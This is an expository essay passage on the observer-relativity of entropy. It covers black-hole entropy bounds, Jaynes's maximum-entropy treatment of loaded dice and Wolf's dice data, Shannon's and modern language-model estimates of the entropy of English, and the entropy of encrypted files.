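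Adami replies that even this maximum depends on a choice of detector. In his view, Planck's constant gives the right cells for a perfect quantum detector of position and momentum, but that detector still averages over internal states it can't reach. The helium-3 nucleus has a spin with two states, and counting them raises the maximum to 35.8 bits. Adami has a point about the spin, but a limit on the total energy also limits which internal states the atom can occupy. Exciting its electrons would take about 300 times the kinetic energy the atom can have in the tube, and exciting the nucleus would take far more. The maximum therefore doesn't keep rising as we consider atoms, then nuclei, then quarks.

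Evidence also suggests that the size of the cells is more than a convention. Jaynes recounts that by 1900, predictions based on classical phase volume disagreed with measured heat capacities and other thermal properties, and that the entropies of real systems were always lower than predicted. The predictions had left out the discreteness of energy levels, which Planck found for radiation, Einstein and Debye for solids, and Bohr for atoms. Physicists thus corrected their list of states in response to experiments.

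A bounded system with limited energy therefore has a finite maximum entropy, but that maximum doesn't determine its actual entropy. An experimenter who has put the helium atom into the longest standing wave, with a known spin, has specified its quantum state completely, so the von Neumann entropy is zero. Someone who agrees about the cells but knows only the length of the tube and the speed limit, and gives every state the same probability, gets the maximum of 35.8 bits.

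Even when the entropy is zero, the experimenter cannot predict every measurement. In the longest standing wave, the atom is most likely to be found near the middle of the tube, and with a detector that divides the tube into eighths, there are 2.59 bits of uncertainty about which eighth the atom will be found in. This uncertainty grows without limit as detectors get finer, as it did for the speck of dust, although no measurement can reveal more than 35.8 bits about which of the states someone prepared.

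If the true entropy were the von Neumann entropy of the true quantum state, an isolated flask of hydrogen in a fully specified state would have zero entropy at any temperature, but the value chemists use is far from zero. The definition works better for part of a larger system. Two spins can be entangled so that the pair has zero entropy while each spin alone has 1 bit, which doesn't come from anyone's ignorance. That entropy still depends on how the world is divided into parts.

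### A ceiling for every observer

The count for the tube assumed that it held one atom. If a region of space could contain anything, quantum field theory allows its contents to vary in infinitely many independent ways, called degrees of freedom. The best-known argument for a finite limit on their number comes from gravity, and Adlam (2023), in *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?*, examines what such a limit would mean.

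Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole with a surface of area A has the entropy

A / 4Għ

where G is the gravitational constant, ħ is h/2π, and the units make Boltzmann's constant and the speed of light equal to 1. Suppose an ordinary region inside a surface of area A had more entropy than this. One could add energy without reducing the entropy until the region collapsed into a black hole of area A, which would then have more entropy than the formula allows. So the formula should limit the entropy of any region with that surface. For a sphere one metre across, the limit is about 4 × 10⁶⁹ bits. The air in such a sphere has about 4 × 10²⁶, so the ceiling is useless as an estimate of the entropy of air, but it is finite.

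The argument assumes that nothing changes too fast, and the limit fails in cases such as gravitational collapse. Raphael Bousso therefore proposed a version that bounds the entropy on a "light-sheet", which is traced out by light rays that leave the surface at right angles and don't spread apart. Adlam thinks this version probably holds everywhere in our universe, at least where a full quantum theory of gravity isn't needed.

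Eanna Flanagan and colleagues, whose argument Adlam reports, think such a bound offers a way around the dependence on observers. Each observer's entropy depends on a coarse-graining, but no coarse-graining can give a system more entropy than its total number of states permits. If the same limit holds for every possible observer, the natural explanation is that it reflects the true number of states.

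Adlam answers with a thought experiment. An opaque sphere contains unknown physics, and the only signals from it light up n LEDs on its surface, which reset every second. An investigator who records the LEDs and looks for laws will probably arrive at a theory in which the interior has n bits' worth of states, however many it really has. Letting the investigator send signals in through the same LEDs changes little. Every outside observer would find the same limit because the channel is narrow. A light-sheet that runs into the past is similar, because it contains the places from which information could reach the surface at a single moment.

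If the LEDs respond to something that happened long before and left no trace in the patterns since, the investigator may suspect a hidden store of information inside. But the investigator could also write the memory into the laws and leave the number of states at n, which Adlam thinks is arguably the more economical theory.

So a bound that holds for all observers has two possible explanations. Adlam calls the bound "ontological" if it limits how many states exist and "epistemic" if it limits how many states outsiders can reach. She doesn't choose between them but stresses that an epistemic bound needn't be subjective, since what a physical observer can find out through a given surface is a physical fact. In the terms used here, it would be relative and objective. The choice matters for black holes because a well-known argument that they destroy information assumes that the area gives the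 total number of their states. Carlo Rovelli has pointed out that the argument fails if there are more states inside than the area indicates.

The best evidence for the ontological reading is that gravity enforces the bound in many cases, and physicists didn't discover it by counting what they could observe. More entropy generally requires more energy, energy bends light rays toward each other, and the light-sheet ends where the rays cross, before it has taken in more entropy than the bound allows. The bending of light doesn't seem to depend on what anyone can know. But Ted Jacobson derived Einstein's equations of gravity in 1995 from a relation between entropy and area, so one can reverse the explanation and treat the bending as a consequence of the limit on entropy. In that case gravity would not be independent evidence about how many states there are.

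## A die of which only the average is known

The number of possible states sets the maximum entropy, but the entropy itself still depends on the probabilities that someone gives to those states. With the loaded die, two players could reason correctly from the same throws and give different probabilities. Jaynes thought a scientific theory shouldn't permit this and proposed a rule to prevent it. He illustrated the rule in lectures at a Brandeis summer school in 1962, with a problem that *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) examines in detail. Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times and tells us only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. What probability should we give to each face on the next throw?

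Many distributions have this average. The die might show only fours and fives, equally often, or a six half the time and each of the other faces a tenth of the time. Jaynes's maximum entropy principle is to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among all those that fit the information. Anyone who chose a different one would be more confident than the information justifies. For instance, someone who chose the distribution with only fours and fives would be certain that the next throw won't be a six, though the average is no reason to rule that out.

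### Finding the maximum

We use natural logarithms, so the entropy H = −Σ pₙ ln pₙ is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Suppose we take a tiny probability 2ε from the four and give ε each to the three and the five. The probabilities still add to 1, and the average stays the same. If H is at its maximum, this shift can change it only by terms of order ε², which requires p₄/p₃ = p₅/p₄. The same argument works for any three neighbouring faces, so the probabilities must rise by the same factor from each face to the next.

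Lagrange's method gives this result for any number of constraints. We subtract each constraint from H, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier:

H − μ(Σ pₙ − 1) − λ(Σ n pₙ − 4.5)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pₙ is zero, so −ln pₙ − 1 − μ − λn = 0, and therefore

pₙ = e^(−λn) / Z, with Z = Σ e^(−λn)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average then determines λ, which a numerical search puts at −0.371, so each face is 1.45 times as probable as the one before it:

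| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy is 1.61 nats, against 1.79 for a fair die.

This choice has an advantage that doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs. In a code designed for these probabilities, the ideal codeword for face n has length ln(1/pₙ) = ln Z + λn. The average length then depends only on the average number of spots, so it is 1.61 nats (2.33 bits) per throw for every die that averages 4.5, however it is loaded. Any other code would average more than 2.33 bits on at least one such die. If the die shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time, a code designed for that die would need only 2.16 bits per throw, 0.17 fewer than Jaynes's code.

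### Energy in place of spots

Jaynes had already taken the same steps in physics. *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) starts from a physicist who knows the average energy of a body but not its microstate. If microstate i has energy Eᵢ, the maximum entropy distribution is

pᵢ = e^(−βEᵢ) / Z

with β in the role of λ. Physicists call this the canonical distribution and use it for a body in contact with a heat bath. Gibbs had derived it in 1902 by an equivalent maximisation, but Jaynes remarks that he never clearly explained why anyone should maximise that particular quantity, and many physicists found the procedure arbitrary. In Jaynes's view, Shannon's uniqueness theorem supplied the missing reason. A second paper in 1957 extended the method to quantum mechanics, with the von Neumann entropy as the quantity to maximise.

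The entropy of the canonical distribution, in nats, is ln Z + β⟨E⟩, where ⟨E⟩ is the average energy. If ⟨E⟩ rises slightly while the energy levels stay where they are, the entropy rises by β times the increase. With fixed levels nobody is doing work on the body, so the added energy is all heat, dQ. Multiplying by Boltzmann's constant gives dS = kβ dQ, which agrees with Clausius's dS = dQ/T if β = 1/kT. The Lagrange multiplier therefore measures temperature, and the Gibbs entropy of this distribution changes exactly as the thermodynamic entropy does. (The die's λ is negative, which would correspond to a negative temperature. A gas can't have one, because its energy has no upper limit.)

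Jaynes concluded that the usual rules of statistical mechanics follow from inference alone, and that they give the best available estimates "whether or not the results agree with experiment". Van Enk thinks physics contributes more than Jaynes allowed. The maximum entropy principle doesn't specify which average to use, and physicists use the average energy because energy is conserved. If they somehow measured the sum of the fourth powers of the molecules' momenta instead, a single collision would change the value, and a distribution based on it would soon be useless.

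### The same information, the same probabilities

Jaynes calls such probabilities "subjective" because they describe a state of knowledge, and examining the die would not reveal the number 0.347. But he also requires them to be "objective", by which he means that they mustn't depend on the personality of the user, so two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. In the terms used here, Jaynes's entropy is relative to a body of information, and it is objective if the rule always produces one answer from that information.

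This requirement separates Jaynes from the personalist school of the statistician Leonard Savage, which allows two people with the same evidence to differ without either being unreasonable. In the earlier game, one player thought beforehand that one die in a thousand was loaded, and the other thought one in ten was. Savage could accept both estimates, but Jaynes would ask what each player knew, and if they knew the same things, he would say that at least one had made a mistake. He thought personal probability belonged to psychology and had no place in applied statistics.

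The rule can't settle every such dispute, because it works only for what Jaynes calls testable information, meaning information that any proposed distribution can be checked against. An average of 4.5 is testable. His example of untestable information is that a certain Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100. Anyone who respects Jones's judgement has learnt something from this, but the rule can't use it. A player's suspicions about a stranger's die are often of this kind, so two players with the same grounds for suspicion may still have no way to agree on a number.

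Jaynes's probabilities aren't frequencies either. Van Enk quotes him as writing that his solution to the dice problem "does not, and cannot, make any statement about frequencies". There is a connection, though, which Jaynes works out by counting sequences. Here are two ways in which 100 throws can average 4.5:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to maximum entropy | 5 | 8 | 12 | 17 | 23 | 35 |
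| Half sixes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The throws in the first row can come in about 87,000 times as many orders as those in the second. For a long series, the logarithm of this ratio is roughly the number of throws times the difference in entropy, so the ratio grows exponentially with the number of throws. The maximum entropy distribution is the set of frequencies that can arise in the greatest number of ways.

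Jaynes imagines a Mr. A, who knows some averages, and a Mr. B, who knows those and one more. Suppose Mr. A knows only that the die averages 4.5, and Mr. B also knows that half the throws were sixes. The other throws must then average 3, so Mr. B assigns each of the other five faces a probability of one tenth. His distribution has an entropy of 1.50 nats, compared with 1.61 for Mr. A's. Both have applied the maximum-entropy rule correctly. But if the die goes on showing a six half the time, Mr. A's predictions will keep failing, and he can conclude that something besides the average constrains the results.

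### Wolf's dice

Around the middle of the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. *Wolf's Dice*, an online analysis of data Jaynes had used, calculates that a fair die should show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53. Wolf's white die showed a six 3,932 times and a four only 2,841 times.

Jaynes analysed this die in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, a 1979 paper that Rosenkrantz reprinted in a 1989 collection. He looked for imperfections that a die-maker might plausibly cause. One comes from the hollows that form the spots. The six has six hollows and the opposite face has only one, so the centre of gravity lies nearer the one and the six tends to land on top. This raises the average number of spots, which was 3.598 for Wolf's die. The other comes from cutting the cube,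 since making two dimensions equal is easier than making the third match them. If the die is slightly too long between the three and the four, those two faces will come up less often than the rest.

| Face | Wolf's frequency | Maximum entropy, average only | Maximum entropy, average and total for 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.141 |
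| 4 | 0.142 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.187 |
| 6 | 0.197 | 0.181 | 0.193 |

Chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit, is calculated by squaring the difference between the observed and predicted counts for each face, dividing by the predicted count, and adding up the results. If the die were fair, chi-squared would be about 5 on average, but Wolf's throws give 271. Predictions based on the average roll alone reduce it only to 199, mainly because threes and fours came up much less often than predicted. Adding the second constraint reduces it to 9.4. Chance would produce a misfit at least that large about one time in forty, so the die may have had a third, smaller defect.

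Jaynes thought the principle was most useful when it failed in this way. He saw the same pattern when classical physics failed to predict heat capacities, where the missing constraint was the discreteness of energy levels. A critic could object that no experiment can refute such a rule, since its defenders can blame every failure on a missing constraint. Jaynes replies that the same is true of all probability calculations. If a coin doesn't behave as the standard theory of independent tosses predicts, we give up the assumption that the tosses are independent or that the chance is 1/2, and we keep the theory of probability. I find nothing wrong with that as a defence of a method of inference, but it means that the success with Wolf's die is partly due to Jaynes's knowledge of how people make dice, since any five independent constraints would have fitted any set of six frequencies exactly.

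### Six, or not six

Applying the rule requires a list of outcomes. Someone who knows nothing about a die gives a six a probability of 1/6 if they list the six faces, but 1/2 if they list "six" and "not six".

Knowing the average doesn't remove this dependence. On an ordinary die, only the spot patterns of the two, the three and the six look different after a quarter turn. Someone who slides the die against the edge of a tray and records the pattern has nine possible outcomes, two of which are sixes. For an average of 4.5, the rule then gives a six a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.35. Van Enk mentions a similar example by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, in which someone also records which sides of the die are visible after the throw.

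A follower of Jaynes has a good answer in this case. The cube can lie against the edge of the tray in 24 positions, since any of six faces can be on top and each allows four quarter turns. A one covers four of these positions, while each pattern for a six covers only two, so the nine patterns shouldn't get equal weight. Giving the 24 positions equal weight restores the original answer. The symmetry of the cube supplies the reference measure, as indifference to shifts did for the speck on the ruler. Someone who has heard only that the outcomes are "six" and "not six", without knowing what kind of object is involved, has less information.

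So "the same information" has to include the list of outcomes and their starting weights. Van Enk points out that for a gas, quantum mechanics determines how to count the states, which makes the canonical distribution unique. Nothing comparable determines how to count the outcomes in dice problems or in most problems outside physics.

### Learning the average

Before the player learns the average, the rule gives a three or a four a combined probability of 1/3. If the average turns out to be 4.5 or 2.5, this probability falls to 0.28, and it falls for every other average except 3.5, which leaves it at 1/3. The player therefore knows in advance that learning the average may lower this probability but can't raise it. This conflicts with the ordinary rules for conditional probability, which require the probability before learning the average to equal the mean of its possible values afterward,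 weighted by how likely each is. The conflict disappears only if the player is certain beforehand that the average will be 3.5.

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published this objection in 1971, using energy levels instead of faces. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that there is no inconsistency, because "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" lead to the same distribution and so mean the same thing. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answers that this begs the question, because the two statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's rule. The first gives positive evidence about the average, while the second expresses a lack of evidence. Gage and Hestenes had argued that equal probabilities imply an expected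 value of 3.5, so a player who assigns them is entitled to be certain of it. Friedman agrees that 3.5 is the player's estimate, but says that the estimate is tentative and doesn't justify certainty. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejects a further defence by Hobson, though he describes the conflict as arising "in a rather special situation".

Much of the disagreement is about whether the throws are independent. A player who thinks that every sequence of throws is equally probable will be practically certain that a long series will average close to 3.5, as the objection requires. But for this player, past throws carry no information about future ones. After hearing that the average was 4.5, the player should use Jaynes's six probabilities for a throw picked at random from those already made, but still give each face 1/6 for the next throw, which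 is the one Jaynes asked about. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* makes this point using the "poorly informed robot" from Jaynes's textbook, which learns nothing from any number of results.

Friedman refuses to assume that the throws are independent, because if the early ones strongly favour certain faces, the later ones probably will too. Someone might assign a probability of 1/6 to each face because they are confident that the die is fair, or because they have no idea how it is loaded. The entropy of the next throw is 1.79 nats in both cases, but the two people should react quite differently to the evidence, so the entropy of a single throw leaves out part of what a person knows.

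### From a past average to an expected value

Van Enk calculates what the second player, who has no idea how the die is loaded, should believe. This player starts by treating every possible set of six chances as equally likely, then uses Bayes's rule to keep only the sets that give an average roll of 4.5. The standard deviations measure how uncertain the player remains about each chance.

| Face | Jaynes | Bayes's rule | Standard deviation |
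|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.196 |

The two sets of probabilities are close, and their entropies differ by only about 0.003 nats. But the standard deviations matter when someone bets on more than one throw. A first six is evidence that the die favours sixes, so the Bayesian player gives two sixes in a row a probability of 0.342² + 0.196², or 0.155, rather than the 0.117 for independent throws. Jaynes admitted that his solution couldn't supply this number.

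The answers differ more clearly if the reported average is 3.5. Jaynes's rule gives every face 1/6, the same as if no average had been reported. The Bayesian player gives 0.141 to the one and the six, 0.166 to the two and the five, and 0.193 to the three and the four. A die that averages 3.5 can show a three as often as five times in six, if all its other throws are sixes, but it can't show a one more than half the time. The combined probability of a three or a four therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.39 for an average of 3.5 and falls to 0.26 for an average of 4.5. Because increases can now balance decreases, Friedman and Shimony's conflict doesn't arise. The Bayesian calculation requires a further assumption, that all sets of chances are equally likely at the start, and someone could reasonably choose a different one.

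Jaynes also treats the average of past throws as the expected value of the next one. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, finds his argument for this step unsatisfactory and shows that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. The step fails for short series. If the die has been thrown once and shown a six, the average is 6, and the only distribution with an expected value of 6 makes another six certain. Laplace's rule of succession gives another six a more sensible probability of 2/7. Jaynes avoided this problem by specifying a very large number of throws. If the die has stable chances, its expected value must then be very close to 4.5. But the step then depends on the assumption of stable chances, which isn't part of the maximum entropy principle.

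Igelspacher, Tumulka and Vogel (2026), in *Grand-Canonical Typicality*, raise a similar doubt about energy. Someone who knows only that their lost car is at latitude 50° north should search along that line. It would be absurd to spread the search over all latitudes so that the average is 50°. Likewise, a physicist who knows the energy of an isolated gas should consider only microstates with that energy, but the canonical distribution includes microstates with other energies.

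For large systems the choice makes little difference. In a gas with 10²³ molecules, the energies that the canonical distribution allows differ from the average by only a few parts in a trillion, so both distributions give practically the same entropy. Van Enk finds the same with imaginary dice. Applying maximum entropy to the chances instead of the faces gives a different result from the Bayesian one for a six-sided die, but the two converge as the number of sides grows. The success of Jaynes's rule in thermodynamics is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because rival rules would have succeeded there too.

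### Stars without observers

Igelspacher and colleagues also object to using an observer's probabilities in physics at all. They argue that if statistical mechanics dealt only with such probabilities, it couldn't treat events that nobody witnessed, such as the formation of stars before humans existed.

They offer an explanation that doesn't involve observers. If a large isolated quantum system has an energy within a narrow range, then for the overwhelming majority of the quantum states the whole system could be in, any small part of it has very nearly the canonical density operator. As with the two entangled spins, the part can have a large entropy while the whole has none, whatever anyone knows.

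"The overwhelming majority" presupposes a measure, a way of weighing states against each other. A follower of Jaynes might suspect that this amounts to assuming equal probabilities again. Igelspacher and colleagues deny it. They define thermal equilibrium as behaving the way most states with the same energy do, so the measure is part of that definition and doesn't express a guess. With an additional assumption about the system's energy states, they also derive that a large system will be in equilibrium at most times, whatever state it starts from.

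Jaynes's *Probability Theory as Logic* warns against the "Mind Projection Fallacy" and argues that probabilities express logical inferences and need not correspond to physical influences. On this view, an astronomer can use probabilities today to work out how a cloud of gas behaved billions of years ago, just as a detective can use them to investigate a crime without witnesses. That answers the charge that the theory can't be applied to early stars. But explaining why the cloud behaved as the astronomer's calculation indicates requires facts about the cloud, including that its microstate wasn't one of the rare ones that would have led to different behavior.

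## A page of English and an encrypted file

Unlike a throw of a die, a letter on a page of English depends on what came before it. Shannon therefore treated writing as the output of a source that produces one symbol at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier symbols. The entropy of the source is the average uncertainty about the next symbol when the earlier ones are known.

His 1948 paper describes this quantity both as the rate at which the source "produces" information and as a measure of how much "choice" goes into selecting an event, or "how uncertain we are of the outcome". Later readers have often treated one description as the real meaning and the other as a figure of speech.

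The text clearly supports the view that entropy belongs to a source with given statistics. Shannon calculates H from the source's own probabilities and proves that it determines the channel capacity needed to transmit the messages. The text also supports describing H as uncertainty, but only for someone who, as Shannon stipulates, knows the probabilities and nothing else about which event will occur. For that person, the uncertainty and the property of the source are the same number. Shannon's definition doesn't cover a receiver with mistaken probabilities, so it doesn't support the idea that H measures whatever a receiver believes.

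One of Shannon's examples shows how the two descriptions differ. Someone picks one of two sources at random and uses it for the whole message. Source 1, picked with probability 0.2, produces five letters equally often and has an entropy of 2.32 bits per letter. Source 2, picked with probability 0.8, favours some of those letters and has an entropy of 2.12 bits per letter. Over long messages, a receiver who doesn't know which source is in use has an average uncertainty of 2.16 bits per letter. But any long message compresses to either 2.32 or 2.12 bits per letter, and the receiver can soon tell which from the letters. The average matches neither source, just as the average entropy of the room with the heater matched neither result of the toss. Shannon mostly set such mixtures aside and assumed that every long message from a source has the same statistics.

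In his introduction to Shannon and Weaver, Weaver also interprets information as the sender's freedom of choice. If the only two possible messages are the King James Bible and the word "Yes", and the sender is equally free to choose either, the situation involves one bit. Weaver adds that it would be misleading to say that either message contains one bit, because the measure applies to the situation as a whole. This fits well with Shannon's definition, under which a page of English has an entropy only as one of the many pages that might have been written.

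### Better predictors, lower figures

Shannon used an alphabet of 27 characters, the letters and the space. Someone who knows only this list has log₂ 27, or 4.75, bits of uncertainty about each character. In Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the figure falls as the predictor takes account of more of the language. The samples below come from the 1948 paper, where Shannon generated text that shared each set of statistics with English:

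| What the predictor uses | Bits per character | Text with only these statistics |
|---|---|---|
| The list of characters | 4.75 | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| The frequency of each character | 4.03 | OCRO HLI RGWR |
| The preceding character as well | 3.32 | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| The two preceding characters | 3.1 | IN NO IST LAT WHEY |

Each figure is the entropy of the artificial language beside it. That figure is higher than the entropy of English, because English has regularities that the artificial language lacks. Shannon defined the entropy of English as the limit these figures approach as the context grows.

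He had no frequency tables for sequences of more than three letters, so he turned to words. He assumed that the nth most common word has a probability of 0.1/n and calculated 11.82 bits per word, or 2.14 per character with spaces included, but the formula actually gives 9.7 bits per word, or about 1.8 per character. Tables of longer phrases would have been impractically large, but anyone who speaks English knows a great deal about which letters are likely to come next.

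### How guesses become bounds

In Shannon's main experiment, a subject saw the beginning of a passage and guessed the next character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject needed one guess for 79 characters, two guesses for 8, and more than five for only 8.

The record of guesses contains the same information as the passage. Shannon imagines that the subject has an identical twin who always makes the same guesses in the same order. If the record starts with 1, 1, 5, the twin's first guess is correct for each of the first two letters, and the fifth guess is correct for the third. So anyone who has the twin can recover the passage from the record, and an efficient code for the numbers is also a code for English.

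Suppose, for example, that the first guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the second the other 20 per cent. A code that treats each guess number separately needs 0.72 bits per character, the entropy of an 80–20 choice. The entropy of the text can't be higher than that, but it might be lower, because some characters may be easier to guess than others. In the extreme case, 60 per cent of the characters are certain and the other 40 per cent are toss-ups between two letters. The subject's first guess is then right for all of the certain characters and half of the toss-ups, which again makes 80 per cent, but the average uncertainty is only 0.4 bits per character. Shannon proved that for an ideal predictor with these success rates no arrangement gives less, so the entropy lies between 0.4 and 0.72 bits per character.

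His data came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew 14 preceding characters, the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits. With about 100 characters, the first guess was right 80 per cent of the time, and the bounds fell to 0.6 and 1.3.

The upper bound holds for any predictor, apart from sampling error. The lower bound requires someone who always guesses letters from most to least probable, which people don't do perfectly. Shannon trusted it anyway, because rough calculations indicated that the formula errs on the low side by more than the subject's mistakes would raise the result. He also used only a hundred samples from one book, and his upper bound rises and falls irregularly as the context grows, though in theory it should never rise.

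Shannon also had a subject guess the characters of a 101-character passage in reverse order. The task felt much harder, but the subject got 66 characters right on the first guess, compared with 70 for a passage of the same length guessed forward. In theory the entropy is the same in both directions, so the entropy of English doesn't measure how difficult a reader finds the guessing.

### Language models in place of the twin

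A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As with the dice, an ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which the model assigned probability p. In practice, arithmetic coding can encode a whole text in very close to the sum of these lengths. The receiver needs a copy of the same model to decode the text, as Shannon's receiver needed the twin.

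*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) tested models of the Qwen3 series on news articles published after the models' release, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, needed 0.60 bits per byte, and a byte is about one character of English. The compression program gzip needed 3.03. At the model's rate, a page of 3,000 characters takes 1,800 bits, against about 14,000 for someone who knows only the alphabet. The articles include capitals and punctuation, which Shannon left out, so the comparison with his bounds is rough. The model also had far more context than the 100 characters in Shannon's 1951 experiment, so its figure could fall below 0.6 without contradicting his result.

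The 0.60 bits leave out the model itself. If the sender also had to transmit the model's parameters at one byte each, the megabyte of news would take about 112,000 bits per byte. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compresses a billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105.4 million bytes, including the decoder and the model's initial parameters, which is 0.84 bits per byte. Its model keeps learning as it compresses the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning, so most of what the model learns never has to be transmitted.

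Other recent figures for prose are similar. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses Shannon's 27 characters and estimates 0.77 bits per character for prose from Project Gutenberg, an online library of older books. That estimate comes from the frequencies of short strings in the text itself. Unlike an estimate from a language model, it could be too low, because frequencies taken from a text fit that text better than they fit the language.

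### Why prediction gives only an upper bound

If the text comes from a source with definite probabilities, the average code length is the source's entropy plus the extra length caused by the model's errors, as it was for the loaded die. This extra length is never negative, so every predictor's average code length is an upper bound on the source's entropy. A single page can compress to less than the average, and a predictor that has memorised the page can compress it to almost nothing, which is why Greene wanted new articles.

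A predictor's failures don't give a lower bound on entropy, because a better predictor might find a pattern that this one missed. For example, *Nacrith* (2026) reports that a compressor built on a language model needed 0.918 bits per byte for a text whose three-byte statistics gave an estimate of 2.49. The compressor used patterns that extend over much longer stretches of text.

Shannon thought the entropy had nearly levelled off at about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four language models. At 100 characters, the code lengths fell within Shannon's bounds. On a large collection of web pages they kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Some characters became almost certain once the model had seen enough of the page.

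This leaves open whether the entropy per character has a floor above zero. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's data and suggested that it might keep shrinking toward zero as the context grows. Scheibner and colleagues find their results compatible with this, though the decline is much slower than the early data would suggest. *Know Your Limits* (2025) says the entropy clearly isn't zero, since writers have some freedom in how they complete a passage. Writers do have that freedom, but it doesn't rule out a limit of zero. If a writer made a fixed number of free choices per chapter and wrote ever longer chapters, the entropy per character would approach zero even though every chapter involved free choices.

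Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly at long contexts. They may have nearly reached the true value, or they may all miss the same patterns, since they have similar designs and learnt from similar text. One of them, Qwen3, was overconfident, like the dice player who expected too many sixes, but to a lesser degree. The entropy of its own probabilities was consistently lower than its average code length.

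### English, or a model of English?

The bound is only as definite as the source it refers to, and English is harder to define as a source than a die is. We can throw a die thousands of times under the same conditions and count the sixes, but a particular sequence of 100 letters has usually occurred only once, so we can't measure how often an E follows it. Shannon's conditional probabilities for long contexts therefore can't be frequencies in existing text.

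The type of writing matters too. Greene's largest model needed 0.56 bits per byte for a papal encyclical and 1.87 for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which Shannon had cited as an extreme of low redundancy. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems had higher code lengths than web pages or Wikipedia articles and did seem to level off. They can't tell how much of this is due to the poems themselves rather than the models having read less poetry. Shannon warned in 1951 that over longer stretches the statistics become "more erratic and uncertain" and depend more on the type of text.

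We might try to make the source definite by picking documents at random from a named collection. The web collection that Scheibner and colleagues used draws on some 365 million documents. Someone who had all of them could specify any one with 28 bits, and every character in it would then be certain. For a document of 10,000 characters, that is 0.003 bits per character. To get a figure near 1, we have to treat the collection as a sample from a much larger population of possible pages, most of which no one has written.

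So the predictors put a bound on a property of a statistical model of English, in which the language is a process with definite probabilities. Shannon's 1948 wording allows for this, since he wrote that a complex enough random process gives "a satisfactory representation" of a source. Counting the bits a particular program needs for a particular text doesn't require this idealisation, and two people who run the program on the text will get the same number whatever they believe about English.

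That number can also be used to compare programs. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies use it as a common measure of their models' progress, and Anthropic publishes its own figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The comparison works whether or not English has a true entropy, because all the models are measured on the same text.

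### A megabyte with a short key

Encryption shows how far a practical upper bound can be from the entropy. Suppose a sender encrypts a one-megabyte message, or 8 million bits, using a publicly known method and a secret key of 128 random bits. A program stretches the key into 8 million bits, called a keystream. Wherever the keystream has a 1, the sender flips the corresponding bit of the message. Anyone with the key can produce the same keystream and flip the bits back.

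How uncertain someone is about the encrypted file depends on what else they have. With both the message and the key, they can work out the whole file, so the entropy is zero. With the message but not the key, they know the file is one of at most 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so the entropy is at most 128 bits, however long the message is. For someone who knows only that the message is ordinary English, the entropy is that of the message plus at most 128 bits for the key. At 1 bit per character, that is about a million bits, far below 8 million.

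These are conditional entropies. Each is the entropy of the same file given different information, so all three people could agree on all three values.

No practical compressor comes near these values. The same English that a language model compressed to 0.60 bits per byte takes the full 8 bits per byte after encryption, because a good keystream leaves no pattern that a practical program could find. Someone who has the message can compare it with the file to recover the keystream, but that doesn't help much with compression, because the keystream looks like 8 million tosses of a fair coin.

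If the sender instead makes the keystream from 8 million coin tosses, the file has 8 million bits of entropy even for someone who has the message. No feasible test can distinguish this file from the one made with the short key, yet their entropies given the message differ by at least 7,999,872 bits.

Someone who has the encrypted file and knows that the message is in English has practically no uncertainty about the key in Shannon's sense, but lacks the computing power to find it. Each byte of English has about 7 bits of redundancy, so after about 128/7, or 18, characters, only one key is likely to produce readable text. Trying every possible key, at a trillion a second, would take about ten billion billion years.

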